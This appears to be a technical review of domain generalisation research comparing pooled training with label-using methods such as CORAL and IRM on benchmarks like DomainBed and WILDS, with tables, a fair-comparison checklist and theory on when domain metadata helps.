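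3. **Look for a missing validation set.** In another experiment on Colored MNIST, Park and colleagues tested SCER without group labels. Their table of dataset sizes lists 50,000 training images, 10,000 test images and no validation images for it. In such a case, ask where the hyperparameters and the stopping point came from.

4. **Check whether validation data also trained the model.** If the researchers fitted a last layer on labelled validation examples, compare the method with others that had the same labels for training.

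5. **Check that the baselines had the same access.** The researchers should have tuned pooled training with the same rule, the same labels and as many combinations of hyperparameters as their own method.

6. **Trace the default settings.** A method may need no tuning because its developers, or those of an earlier method, already tuned it on the same benchmark with group labels. Such settings may not carry over to a new dataset.

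7. **Repeat the selection without the labels.** If the researchers logged average and worst-class validation accuracy for each checkpoint, along with its test results, they can do this without training anything again. The drop in test performance estimates what a user without those labels would lose.

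## Comparing the methods with ordinary pooled training

On most benchmarks, methods that use environment labels do about as well in new environments as carefully tuned pooled training. Choices such as which pretrained network to start from and how long to train usually make a bigger difference than using the labels. Some of these methods do slightly better than pooled training on particular datasets, but flaws in the benchmarks make it hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from the labels.

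### DomainBed

By 2020 researchers had proposed dozens of domain generalisation methods but had tested them with different networks, datasets and tuning. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed to compare them under the same conditions. The 2021 version covers 14 algorithms, including pooled training, and seven image datasets. Five of the datasets are Colored MNIST, PACS, VLCS, OfficeHome and TerraIncognita. The other two are Rotated MNIST, where each domain shows handwritten digits at a different angle, and DomainNet, which has about 587,000 images in six styles, from photographs to quick drawings.

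For each algorithm and dataset, they did the following:

1. Hold out one domain for testing, and set aside 20% of every other domain for choosing hyperparameters.
2. Train 20 models, each with a different random combination of hyperparameters. For everything except the digits, start from a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.
3. Keep one of the 20 models and measure its accuracy on the held-out domain.
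4. Do the same with every other domain as the test domain, then repeat the whole procedure twice with fresh random choices.

The comparison required training 58,000 models. Every method, including pooled training, was tested with the same number of hyperparameter combinations, so a difference in scores can't come from a larger search. The table shows ten of the algorithms, and the other four scored between 65.6% and 66.2% with pooled validation.

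| Average accuracy (%) | Pooled validation | Same, without DomainNet | Leave-one-domain-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORAL | 67.5 | 71.8 | 65.0 |
| SagNet | 67.2 | 71.8 | 63.6 |
| Mixup | 66.7 | 71.4 | 63.8 |
| MLDG | 66.7 | 71.0 | 64.0 |
| Pooled training | 66.6 | 70.9 | 63.2 |
| DANN | 66.1 | 70.7 | 63.4 |
| V-REx | 65.6 | 71.0 | 60.6 |
| IRM | 65.4 | 70.6 | 62.0 |
| Group DRO | 64.8 | 70.1 | 62.7 |
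| MMD | 63.3 | 70.0 | 60.7 |

CORAL, which matches the covariances of features between domains, has the best average with pooled validation, but it leads pooled training by only 0.9 points. None of the improvements over pooled training was statistically significant. SagNet, which came second, doesn't need domain labels. *Connecting Domains and Contrasting Samples* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists it among the few methods that make no explicit use of them.

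Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that no algorithm beats pooled training by more than one point under any of their three selection rules. Their results support this for two of the rules, but under leave-one-domain-out selection CORAL leads by 1.8 points. That lead is weak evidence for CORAL, because nearly two thirds of it comes from Colored MNIST and TerraIncognita, where results also varied a lot across the three repeats.

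The low scores of IRM, V-REx and MMD (a method that matches feature distributions) come largely from DomainNet, where IRM reached 33.9% and pooled training 40.9%. Without DomainNet, V-REx is level with pooled training and IRM is 0.3 points behind. Stopping training too early was probably part of the problem. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, trained three times as long on DomainNet because the training loss was still falling at DomainBed's usual limit. IRM then scored 39.1%, while MMD and pooled training both scored 39.3%. They also started from a differently pretrained network and tried a lower range of penalty weights for MMD, so longer training may not be the only reason the gap closed.

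CORAL's lead on OfficeHome is harder to dismiss. It scored 68.7%, compared with 66.5% for pooled training, each with a standard error of 0.3. That gap would be convincing as the only comparison, but the same table has 91 (13 algorithms on seven datasets), and a few large differences will turn up by chance.

### A larger network helps more

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also ran pooled training with ResNet-18, a smaller network than ResNet-50. Using ResNet-50 instead raised average accuracy by 3.7 points, about four times CORAL's lead over pooled training. This average understates the effect because it includes both digit datasets, which used a different network throughout. On the other five datasets, ResNet-50 raised accuracy by about 5.2 points, while CORAL's lead was 1.3 points.

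This also helps explain why pooled training compared so well with previously published methods. With ResNet-50 and careful tuning, it averaged 81.9% accuracy on four standard datasets. The best previously published results for each dataset averaged 81.6%, but some of those methods used the smaller ResNet-18.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz caution that a negative result applies only to the setting tested, and they doubt that all of their datasets make sense. Anyone who wanted to classify cartoons, for example, could collect and label a few. They suggest hospitals and self-driving cars in different cities as more realistic tests. They recommend using either pooled training or CORAL.

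### WILDS

WILDS uses more realistic data than DomainBed. Koh and colleagues worked with specialists in each application to choose datasets where a real shift, such as a new hospital, substantially reduces accuracy. They left out several candidates where the shift made little difference, including object recognition for self-driving cars in different places. They also required every dataset to record its domains, so that methods could learn from them. This should suit methods that use domain labels, because each dataset has a substantial drop in accuracy that the labels might help to reduce.

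Sener and Koltun (2023), in *Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk*, give scores for pooled training and CORAL on seven of the datasets, both on examples that resemble the training data and on the shifted test data. They also tested Fish, a method that encourages the gradients from different domains to point the same way:

| Dataset and measure | Pooled, familiar data | Pooled, shifted data | CORAL, familiar data | CORAL, shifted data | Fish, shifted data |
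|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides, accuracy | 93.2 | 70.3 | 95.4 | 59.5 | 74.7 |
| Camera traps, macro F1 | 47.0 | 31.0 | 43.5 | 32.8 | 22.0 |
| Satellite images, accuracy in worst region | 58.3 | 32.8 | 55.0 | 31.0 | 34.6 |
| Molecules, average precision | 27.8 | 27.2 | 18.4 | 17.9 | 22.6 |
| Product reviews, accuracy for 10th-percentile reviewer | 57.3 | 53.8 | 55.1 | 52.9 | 53.3 |
| Code completion, accuracy | 75.4 | 67.9 | 70.6 | 65.9 | 65.6 |
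| Poverty mapping, correlation | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.35 |

Macro F1 combines precision and recall for each species and averages over species, so rare species count as much as common ones. On the shifted data, pooled training beats CORAL on every dataset except the camera traps, and beats Fish on five of the seven.

On the tissue slides, scores for the new hospital have standard deviations of 6 to 8 points across runs that differ only in their random seed. Fish's 4.4-point lead over pooled training could therefore easily be chance, even though it is an average over ten runs. CORAL's 10.8-point deficit is probably real, though.

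*Improving Baselines in the Wild* reports that small hyperparameter changes raised the baseline scores of standard training by a relatively large margin, mainly on the satellite images. On the camera traps, validation scores correlated only weakly with test scores, which makes it hard to choose a good model with any method.

### The WILDS leaderboards since then

The best scores have risen a great deal, mostly because of better pretraining and data augmentation. WILDS 2.0 added unlabelled data to eight datasets but left the labelled data and measures unchanged, so older scores remain comparable.

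For the camera traps, FLYP ranks first on Wizwand's third-party leaderboard, *Multiclass Classification on iWildCam WILDS 2.0 (OOD)*, with a macro F1 of 46.0. FLYP fine-tunes a model the same way it was pretrained, by matching images to text. Pooled training of a large vision transformer, a newer type of image network, scored 41.4. The best CORAL entry, an improved version by Sener and Koltun, used a smaller network and scored 34.6. Because the networks differ in size, the ranking can't isolate the effect of the labels.

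On the tissue slides, Wizwand's *Medical Image Classification on Camelyon17 OOD WILDS (test)* lists a vision transformer pretrained without class labels at 95.4%. Pooled training with augmentation designed for this kind of image reached 92.1%, and the improved CORAL 75.2%. MBDG, which learns how images change between domains and trains on images altered in the same way, scored 93.3%. This suggests that a method can benefit from differences between hospitals by using them to create new training images. The top entries date from 2022 for the camera traps and 2024 for the slides, so both lists probably miss recent work.

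There is also a possible exception outside images. GOOD's *Leaderboard*, which covers shifts in graph data, includes a task of predicting whether molecules inhibit HIV. In two versions where molecule size shifts, DANN averaged 62.4 and 65.2 over ten runs, while pooled training averaged 59.2 and 61.9. The differences are nearly three standard errors. When the scaffold shifted instead, DANN scored slightly lower than pooled training in both versions.

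### ERM++

Pooled training has itself improved since DomainBed. Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2023), in *ERM++*, tuned parts of it that earlier comparisons had left fixed. Their main concern was that a network forgets useful things from pretraining when it trains on a few narrow domains. With a ResNet-50, they made six changes, listed here with the drop in average accuracy when they removed each one:

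1. Train until validation accuracy stops improving, then reduce the learning rate to a tenth. Do this twice and stop at the third plateau (0.5 points).
2. Retrain with the same schedule on all the data, including the validation set (1.2 points).
3. Start from better pretrained weights (1.3 points).
4. Train only the new final layer for a few hundred steps before the rest, because its large initial gradients would otherwise disturb the pretrained features (0.2 points).
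5. Average the network's weights over the course of training (3.0 points).
6. Let the normalisation layers use statistics from the current batch, which adds some noise (0.6 points).

Together these raised average accuracy on five DomainBed datasets from 64.2% to 68.9%. The paper describes the gain as over 5%, which fits the original DomainBed baseline of 63.3% on these datasets slightly better than it fits the stronger baseline in the paper's own table.

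The gain was much larger for ViT-B/16, a medium-sized vision transformer, where accuracy rose from 61.1% to 78.6%. For this network, Teterwak and colleagues also trained only the attention layers, which added 1.6 points. But the 61.1% baseline is very weak, since a CLIP model of the same size averages 68.3% on these datasets with no further training. Much of the 17.5-point gain therefore probably comes from ERM++ avoiding damage that ordinary fine-tuning did. Part of it also comes from starting with DINOv2, which was pretrained on 142 million unlabelled images. Starting from CLIP, ERM++ reached 76.9%.

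ERM++ takes fairly little computation. With a shorter limit on training, it scored 68.4% with the ResNet-50. MIRO, which keeps the network's features close to the pretrained ones, used twice as much computation and scored 68.1%. DIWA, which averages the weights of many separately trained networks, used 15 times as much and scored 68.0%. The full version of ERM++ scores another half a point higher than the shorter one but uses up to four times the computation.

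Domain labels might still help when added to a better baseline. Teterwak and colleagues combined ERM++ with MIRO, DIWA and another weight-averaging method, SWAD, but none of these relies on domain labels, so the results don't test this. The closest evidence is an earlier combination of SWAD with CORAL, which does use domain labels. It averaged 67.3%, compared with 66.9% for SWAD alone, so CORAL may still add a little.

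### Methods that can turn into pooled training

Penalty methods behave like pooled training when the penalty weight is close to zero, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz give this as the reason why most methods in DomainBed can match pooled training. A tie can therefore mean that the hyperparameter search selected a tiny weight, which effectively turned the penalty off, or that it selected a large weight and the penalty didn't help. Average accuracy can't distinguish these cases, so researchers should report the selected weights.

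A method with more hyperparameters also has a larger space to search with the same 20 random combinations. If half of the range for the penalty weight makes training fail, only about ten combinations are left for finding a good learning rate, while pooled training can use all 20. The comparison fairly reflects what a user would face, but it underestimates what the method could do with a better search.

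The pooled baseline also uses domain labels, to balance its training batches. ERM++ and DomainBed both fill each batch with equal numbers of images from every training domain (32 per domain by default in DomainBed), which gives a small domain as much weight as a large one. These comparisons therefore measure what a special training method adds to balanced batches, and may understate the total value of having the labels.

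### When the penalty raises training error

Sener and Koltun have a different explanation for the poor results of penalty methods. The error on a new domain is the sum of two parts:

$$R^{\text{new}} = R^{\text{train}} + \big(R^{\text{new}} - R^{\text{train}}\big)$$

A penalty is meant to reduce the second part, the gap between training domains and new ones, but it can also increase the first part by making the network fit the training domains less well. On code completion, accuracy drops on shifted data by 4.7 points with CORAL and by 7.5 points with pooled training, so CORAL narrows the gap. However, CORAL is 4.8 points less accurate than pooled training on unshifted data, and it is still 2.0 points less accurate on shifted data.

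They therefore minimise the penalty only among models that already minimise the training error. In practice, their method compares two steps for each weight in the network, the one pooled training would take and an equally large one in the opposite direction. It uses whichever lowers the penalty, subject to a limit on how far the whole update may differ from that of pooled training. The limit shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{t}$, where $t$ is the number of epochs, so training becomes more and more like pooled training.

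With this change, CORAL scored 75.2% on the tissue slides, 34.6 on the camera traps, 33.9% on the satellite images, 68.3% on code completion and 0.49 on poverty mapping, all better than pooled training. It was still behind on molecules, at 25.8, and was also behind on product reviews, at 53.7% against 53.8%. The text says that the improved CORAL beats pooled training on six of the seven datasets, but the scores show it ahead on five. Unlike the gain on poverty mapping, the gains on camera traps and code completion are well outside the variation between runs.

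The method needs a separate gradient for each domain, which slows training: one epoch on the tissue slides took 72 minutes instead of 19. Sener and Koltun gave all methods the same total training time, so the improved CORAL trained for fewer epochs, and its gains can't come from extra computation. On DomainBed, where they applied the same change, CORAL rose from 67.5% to 68.2% and V-REx from 65.6% to 67.7%. More than half of the gain for V-REx came from DomainNet, which again suggests that its earlier score there was low because the method had failed to fit the training data.

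Excess training error doesn't explain every result. On the tissue slides, the original CORAL did better than pooled training on familiar data but much worse at the new hospital. The fix is also unsuitable for problems like Colored MNIST, where the invariant predictor has a higher training error than one that relies on colour. Sener and Koltun acknowledge this limitation and assume that a single model can do well on both the training domains and the new ones, which is plausible for most of WILDS.

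### What the network learned before the comparison

A test domain may be absent from the training domains but still resemble the data used for pretraining. To measure how much the training domains contribute, Yu and colleagues took a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and trained either the whole network or only its last layer on those domains. When the test domain was photographs from PACS, training only the last layer gave 97.7% accuracy and training the whole network gave 97.4%. When it was sketches, which look very different from ImageNet images, training only the last layer gave 45.9% and training the whole network gave 77.1%.

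On OfficeHome, freezing the network raised average accuracy from 65.5% to 67.9%. This is slightly more than the gain from CORAL in DomainBed, so a method could do well on this dataset just by preserving pretrained features. Yu and colleagues call this a leak of test information. The leak is a problem only for comparing methods, since anyone who wants an accurate classifier should use the best pretrained network available.

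They recommend networks pretrained without class labels, such as those trained with MoCo. With a MoCo-v2 ResNet-50, freezing all but the last layer lowered accuracy on OfficeHome from 57.3% to 43.4%, so the result depended much more on what the network learned from the training domains. This doesn't prove that the leak is gone, because features learned without class labels may be harder for a single layer to use.

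CORAL's lead on OfficeHome grew to 5.3 points with these weights (62.6% against 57.3%). This is evidence against the idea that CORAL does well there only by preserving what the network learned from ImageNet's labels.

Models pretrained on web images raise the same problem on a larger scale. Teterwak and colleagues took 200 images from each test dataset and looked for copies in LAION-400M, a public collection of 400 million web images with captions. They found copies of 9% of the PACS images, 8% of those from OfficeHome and 7.5% of those from DomainNet, but none from the other datasets they checked. They also compared CLIP without further training to ERM++ starting from CLIP or DINOv2:

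| Accuracy (%) | CLIP, no further training | ERM++ from CLIP | ERM++ from DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 96.1 | 96.2 | 96.8 |
| VLCS | 82.4 | 83.2 | 82.4 |
| OfficeHome | 82.3 | 85.9 | 86.7 |
| DomainNet | 57.7 | 61.1 | 59.8 |
| TerraIncognita | 23.1 | 59.5 | 67.4 |
| Satellite images | 19.7 | 48.2 | 54.8 |
| Tissue slides | 55.3 | 93.7 | 95.9 |

On PACS, training on the source domains adds 0.1 points to CLIP's zero-shot accuracy, so domain labels have almost no room to improve it. CLIP's pretraining data probably includes many ordinary photographs of the same kinds of object. Copies of the benchmark images in that data can't fully explain the result, because VLCS shows the same pattern without any copies. Camera-trap photos, satellite images and tissue slides are still useful tests because CLIP does badly on them without training on the task.

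The results also count against Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's conjecture that a network's accuracy on ImageNet mainly determines how well it generalises. Teterwak and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 with weights tuned heavily for ImageNet. It scored 80.4% on ImageNet, compared with 76.1% for the standard weights, but only 62.3% on the domain generalisation datasets, compared with 66.6%.

### Domain labels with stronger networks

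Yu and colleagues provide the closest like-for-like comparison of label-using methods on a vision transformer. They tested ten methods on PACS, VLCS, OfficeHome, DomainNet and NICO++. For each method they tried ten combinations of hyperparameters and ran the best one twice more. The ResNet-50 with ImageNet labels is the older DomainBed setting, with most scores taken from existing results:

| Average accuracy (%) | ResNet-50, ImageNet labels | ResNet-50, MoCo-v2 | ViT-B/16, MoCo-v3 |
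|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 69.6 | 65.7 | 71.8 |
| CORAL | 70.9 | 67.8 | 71.9 |
| IRM | 67.5 | 65.5 | 71.6 |
| Group DRO | 67.6 | 64.9 | 71.3 |
| MMD | 65.8 | 65.9 | 67.0 |
| SWAD | 72.9 | 69.0 | 73.8 |

CORAL leads pooled training by 1.3 and 2.1 points with the two ResNets, but by 0.1 with the vision transformer. With the transformer it also loses its advantage on OfficeHome, scoring 67.8% against 68.0% for pooled training. The network and the pretraining changed together, so it isn't clear which of them shrank CORAL's lead. SWAD, which needs no domain labels, beats pooled training by at least two points in every column.

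The rankings of the other methods also change quite a bit. Fishr, which aligns gradients between domains, came third with weights pretrained on ImageNet labels and eighth with MoCo-v2 weights. If a paper tests only one set of pretrained weights, the method that ranks first may therefore not rank first with another set.

Papers on newer methods that use domain labels report larger gains, but often against old baselines. *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (Yeom, Chae and colleagues, 2026) proposes RC-ALIGN, which uses domain labels to repeatedly hold out one training domain, as MLDG does, and to pull each image's features towards the average for the same class in other domains. With a ResNet-50, it averages 73.0% on PACS, VLCS, OfficeHome and TerraIncognita, compared with 68.9% for pooled training.

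That baseline is the 2021 DomainBed result. On the same four datasets, ERM++ averages 73.4%, or 72.3% without its better initial weights. The 72.3% figure is the fairer comparison because RC-ALIGN also starts from ordinary ImageNet weights. Using it reduces RC-ALIGN's lead from 4.1 points to 0.7. Wei and colleagues' method averages 74.1% on these datasets with the same type of network and no domain labels. It trains on pairs of images from the same class and keeps the features close to the pretrained ones.

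RC-ALIGN looks more promising when classes are unbalanced and their proportions differ between domains. On five datasets that researchers had altered in this way, it averaged 81.7%, compared with 77.6% for pooled training and 79.2% for a much simpler remedy, retraining only the classifier with balanced classes. Yeom and colleagues took the other methods' scores from an earlier publication, so RC-ALIGN's 2.5-point lead over classifier retraining may partly reflect differences in training.

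As of 2026, there is little sign that domain labels raise average accuracy on the standard image benchmarks once pooled training uses a strong network and good settings. Evidence on very large networks is limited. ViT-B/16 has about 86 million parameters, small by current standards, and Yeom and colleagues still used a ResNet-50 for their main comparison.

### A checklist for a fair comparison

A team that wants to know whether its domain labels are worth using can test a label-using method against pooled training as follows:

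1. Start both from the same pretrained weights and use the same network. Better initial weights alone were worth 1.3 points in ERM++.

2. Give pooled training every improvement that doesn't depend on the labels, including weight averaging, augmentation and a suitable training length. Run it again instead of copying a score from an old paper.

3. Allow both the same number of hyperparameter combinations and the same total computation, and choose between the resulting models with the same rule. Report the penalty weight that the search selected. If it is close to zero, the comparison says little about the penalty.

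4. Check that training has converged. IRM's large deficit on DomainNet almost vanished in a later comparison with longer training.

5. Report accuracy on the training domains as well as the new ones. A method that narrows the gap but fits the training data badly may need a different optimiser, while one that fits well and still fails needs a different penalty.

6. Measure the pretrained model before any training on the task, and again after training only its last layer. If either score is close to the final one, choose a harder dataset, preferably one from the intended application.

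7. Run the label-using method once more with the domain labels shuffled. If it does just as well, the gain comes from something else in the method, such as extra regularisation.

8. Repeat the whole experiment, including the choice of hyperparameters, at least three times, and more often if the scores vary as much as they do on the tissue slides. Use several test domains and report each one separately, because an average can hide one large failure or depend on a single lucky result.

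## When domain information improves on pooled training

Pooled training is hard to beat when the same classifier is best in every domain, which is at least roughly true of most standard image benchmarks. For example, a classifier can correctly label a photograph and a sketch of a dog without information about the style. Domain information should help under posterior drift, where the correct prediction for the same input differs between domains, provided the model has some information about the domain of each input. It should also help when a correlation that the pooled model relied on doesn't hold in the test environment. Researchers disagree about how often this happens outside artificial datasets.

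### What knowing the domain is worth

Zhu and colleagues compare the lowest error rates that any classifier could reach, depending on what it knows when it makes a prediction:

- $R^*_{\text{pool}}$, if it knows only the input $X$
- $R^*_{\text{info}}$, if it also knows some metadata $M$ about the domain, such as an annotator's age or the style of an image
- $R^*_{\text{full}}$, if it knows exactly which domain the input comes from

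More information can't raise the lowest achievable error, so

$$R^*_{\text{pool}} \geq R^*_{\text{info}} \geq R^*_{\text{full}}$$

All three are averages over test domains from the same population as the training domains.

IRM, CORAL and group DRO use domain labels in training, but their classifiers receive only the input at test time. Their average error therefore can't go below $R^*_{\text{pool}}$, which pooled training reaches given enough data and a flexible enough model. These methods can still have lower error than pooled training when data are limited, or when the test domain comes from a different population, as in Colored MNIST.

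Take one sentence that two equally common populations of annotators read differently. Annotators in population A call it positive with probability 0.9, and those in population B with probability 0.2. The average is 0.55, so the pooled classifier predicts "positive" for everybody. An informed classifier predicts "positive" for A and "negative" for B. A third classifier knows only the annotator's age group, which matches the population 80% of the time:

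| Classifier | Error in A | Error in B | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 10% | 80% | 45% |
| Knows the age group | 26% | 32% | 29% |
| Knows the population | 10% | 20% | 15% |

Zhu and colleagues prove that the gain from metadata lies between two bounds. Write $f_{\text{pool}}$ and $f_{\text{info}}$ for the best classifiers without and with metadata. The margin is the probability of the most likely label minus that of the second most likely, given the input and the metadata. Then

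$$\mathbb{E}\big[\text{margin}(X,M)\cdot \mathbb{1}\{f_{\text{pool}} \neq f_{\text{info}}\}\big] \;\leq\; R^*_{\text{pool}} - R^*_{\text{info}} \;\leq\; P\big(f_{\text{pool}} \neq f_{\text{info}}\big)$$

The upper bound is how often the two classifiers disagree. The lower bound also counts how confident the informed classifier is when they do.

In the example, the classifier that is given the population disagrees with the pooled one only for population B, which is half the time, so the upper bound is 0.50. The margin there is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so the lower bound is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30. The actual gain is 0.45 − 0.15 = 0.30, which equals the lower bound. The two are always equal with two classes, because whenever the classifiers disagree, the pooled one predicts the second most likely label.

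Domains can differ a lot without any gain from domain information. If population B called the sentence positive with probability 0.6, both classifiers would predict "positive" for everybody and err 25% of the time. With a probability of 0.45, their predictions for B would differ, but the margin would be only 0.1 and the gain 0.05.

A further theorem gives a minimum gain for a class of problems. If the margin is at least $c$ everywhere, and the informed classifier's predictions for the same input under two independently drawn metadata values differ with probability at least $\epsilon$, the gain is at least $c\,\epsilon/2$. In the example, $c$ is 0.6 and $\epsilon$ is 0.5, so the bound is 0.15, half the true gain.

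Invariance methods cannot handle posterior drift, because the input may then contain no invariant feature. Domain-informed training instead learns a separate rule for each kind of domain.

### Experiments with domain-informed training

Zhu and colleagues' method is ordinary training with the metadata as an extra input. In their first experiment, annotators rated the sentiment of sentences on a five-point scale, and about 40% of the labels disagreed. The training set has 59,235 labelled sentences from 1,481 annotators, and the metadata is a profile of the annotator, with age, race, region, income, education, politics and several other items. The researchers wrote the profile into the text that a BERT language model received along with the sentence:

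| Method | Domain information at test time | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| IRM | No | 48.1 |
| CORAL | No | 48.4 |
| Group DRO | No | 49.1 |
| Pooled training | No | 49.1 |
| D3G | Yes | 54.2 |
| Domain-informed training | Yes | 90.5 |

D3G trains a separate output layer for each training domain and uses metadata to weight the layers' predictions. This works less well when there are many domains with little data from each. An earlier method that represents each annotator separately reached 64.6% with BERT.

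A gain of 41 points is suspiciously large for a demographic profile, since people of the same age, income and politics still disagree about sentences. Zhu and colleagues describe the reviewers in their next experiment as unseen in training, but don't say this about the 878 annotators in the test set. The profile is detailed enough to identify individuals, so if some of these annotators also labelled training sentences, the model could have learned each person's habits. The result would then hold only for annotators seen in training.

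When the language model was frozen and only a small classifier was trained on top, a linear classifier gained less than one point from the profile, while a small neural network gained 23 points with one language model and 30 with another. This makes sense because a linear classifier can learn that some people are more positive in general, but not that a particular kind of person reads a particular kind of sentence differently.

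In the second experiment, the task is to predict star ratings for Amazon reviews, and the metadata consists of 20 other reviews by the same person, without their ratings. On 1,334 new reviewers, the metadata raised average accuracy from 72.2% to 73.4%, and accuracy for the 10th-percentile reviewer from 55.1% to 56.4%. Both gains are about as large as the uncertainty in the pooled scores. Average accuracy was also higher with the metadata in all four comparisons with frozen language models, by 0.2 to 1.1 points. The effect is therefore probably real but small, apparently because most of what makes a reviewer generous or harsh doesn't show in their writing.

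The third experiment uses PACS, where a single classifier should suit all four styles. The metadata is a short description such as "a pencil sketch":

| Accuracy on PACS (%) | Smallest model, pooled | Smallest model, informed | Largest model, pooled | Largest model, informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 95.0 | 95.4 | 98.6 | 98.6 |
| DINOv2 | 87.6 | 89.0 | 96.1 | 96.3 |
| DINOv3 | 91.7 | 93.3 | 95.4 | 96.2 |

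Metadata can help even here because a simple classifier may be unable to represent the rule that suits all domains. Suppose the input is a single number that lies between 0 and 2 in one domain, where the label changes at 1, and between 4 and 6 in another, where the label changes at 5. No single threshold classifies both domains correctly, so a pooled linear classifier gets half of the rarer domain wrong. Giving the classifier the domain as an input fixes the problem, but so would using a more flexible classifier. The gains on PACS mostly shrink with larger models, as expected under this explanation, though the medium-sized DINOv3 model gained 2.7 points, more than the smallest one.

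### Metadata at test time

For IRM, a project only has to collect a domain label like "hospital 3", and only for training. Domain-informed training also needs a description of every new domain, in terms that the model can relate to its training domains. The make of the scanner and the share of emergency patients might help, but a label like "hospital 6" would be useless.

Some projects can't provide this domain information. A service that labels comments as offensive for individual readers would need a profile of each reader. The annotator profiles include race and political opinions, which would fall under the EU's legal limits on sensitive data. Unlabelled examples from the new domain can replace a profile, as in the review experiment, but the model can't use them for a reviewer's first review.

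### Benchmarks where both accuracies rise together

Pooled training may also do well because the benchmarks don't test what the methods are designed to do. Across models, accuracy in the test environment rises almost linearly with accuracy in the training environments on most benchmarks, a pattern called accuracy on the line. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that a benchmark with this pattern can't reward removing spurious features.

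A shift between training and test reveals reliance on a spurious feature only if it is large enough to make that feature harmful. In Colored MNIST, a classifier that follows colour is 85% accurate in training, compared with 75% for one that follows shape, and it does worse at test only because the colours reverse there. If colour instead agreed with the label 80% of the time at test, it would still be a spurious feature, but a method that successfully removed it would lose five points of test accuracy.

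Salaudeen and colleagues derive conditions for this and show that the rising line disappears when they hold. Their audit of leading datasets found that most still show the line. According to Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), the datasets came from DomainBed and WILDS. The audit supports the conclusion that ties with pooled training on these datasets are weak evidence about how domain generalisation methods handle harmful correlations, not that the methods fail in general. *DomainBed* may not have been intended to test this, since *Spawrious* (2023) points out that the DomainBed datasets other than Colored MNIST weren't about spurious correlations.

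The critics' main real example is a classifier for collapsed lungs. Many of the X-rays that showed the condition also showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after diagnosing it, and the model learned to rely on the tube. Hospitals generally treat the condition the same way, so the tube can remain a good predictor at a new hospital. Suppose 80% of the patients with collapsed lungs already have a tube, and the other 20% are untreated and still need the diagnosis. A model that detects 99% of the treated patients and 50% of the untreated ones finds 89% overall. A model that detects 85% of both groups scores lower at every hospital, even though it finds more of the untreated patients.

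### Subsets where the better models do worse

Failures like this can hide in an average. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, looked for subsets of the test data on which the line slopes downwards. They trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset and recorded which test examples each one classified correctly. Their method, OODSelect, then searches for a subset of a given size on which accuracy has the most negative correlation with accuracy in the training environments. The largest subsets with a correlation of −0.3 or lower were:

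| Dataset | Test examples | Largest subset | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| CivilComments | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Tissue slides, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| VLCS | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Tissue slides, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| TerraIncognita | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| PACS | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

On the chest X-rays, the correlation is 0.86 for all test images and −0.60 for the selected ones. Models with better overall performance did worse on patients with pleural conditions (which affect the lining of the lungs) or an enlarged area around the heart. In TerraIncognita, the selected images include partly hidden bobcats and infrared shots, while the excluded ones include bobcats in the middle of the frame in daylight.

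Salaudeen and colleagues searched for subsets with negative correlations using one set of models, then used other models to measure the correlations, which rules out flukes of particular models. Random subsets kept the positive correlation. The most frequently misclassified examples had a weak one, so the selected examples aren't simply hard. A negative correlation shows that models that did better elsewhere did worse on these examples. It doesn't identify the feature responsible, and it could have causes other than a spurious feature.

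News coverage has somewhat overstated the result. Jarvis (2026), in *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, quotes one of the researchers as saying that the model that is best on average could be the worst for 6% to 75% of the new data. But a correlation of −0.3 is only a weak tendency for models that do better overall to do worse on these subsets, and on most of them the best model overall need not be near the worst.

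### The case for the benchmarks

The rise in accuracy on new domains with accuracy on the training domains may simply reflect the shifts that occur in practice, such as those in WILDS. If the model that is more accurate at five hospitals is usually also more accurate at a sixth, choosing the most accurate pooled model is good advice for most hospitals. A benchmark made only of correlations that reverse at test time would favour methods that give up accuracy to guard against a rare kind of shift.

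*An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) added artificial correlations to medical data and found that domain generalisation methods beat pooled training significantly only when the correlation was extreme. In that case, pooled training did worse than chance in a test environment where the correlation was reversed. The domain generalisation methods did better but still fell far short of a model trained without the artificial correlation.

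Both sides could be right about different uses. A hospital that wants to know how many mistakes to expect would naturally use an average over all patients, but that average can't show whether the mistakes are concentrated among untreated patients. The subsets also suggest that harmful correlations are more common in ordinary test data than the overall line implies, particularly in medicine.

Strong results with large pretrained models don't show whether domain information improves on pooled training either, since the pretraining data may have included the test domain. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan et al., 2025) trained CLIP models on web data with controlled mixtures of photographs and renditions such as drawings. Much of the models' performance on a domain came from training examples of that domain.

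### Label noise

Wrong class labels can also determine whether pooled training relies on a spurious feature. Qiao and Low (2024), in *Understanding Domain Generalization*, consider a large model that fits all its training data, including the mislabelled examples. The model can use either the invariant or the spurious feature and memorise the examples whose labels that feature doesn't predict. Memorising requires larger weights, and training tends towards the solution that needs the smaller weights.

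Let $p$ be the share of the $n$ training examples where the spurious feature agrees with the correct label, and $\eta$ the probability that a label is wrong. The invariant feature predicts every correct label, so a model using it has to memorise $n\eta$ examples. A model using the spurious feature has to memorise more, and the difference is

$$n\big[(1-p)(1-\eta) + p\,\eta\big] - n\eta = n(1-p)(1-2\eta)$$

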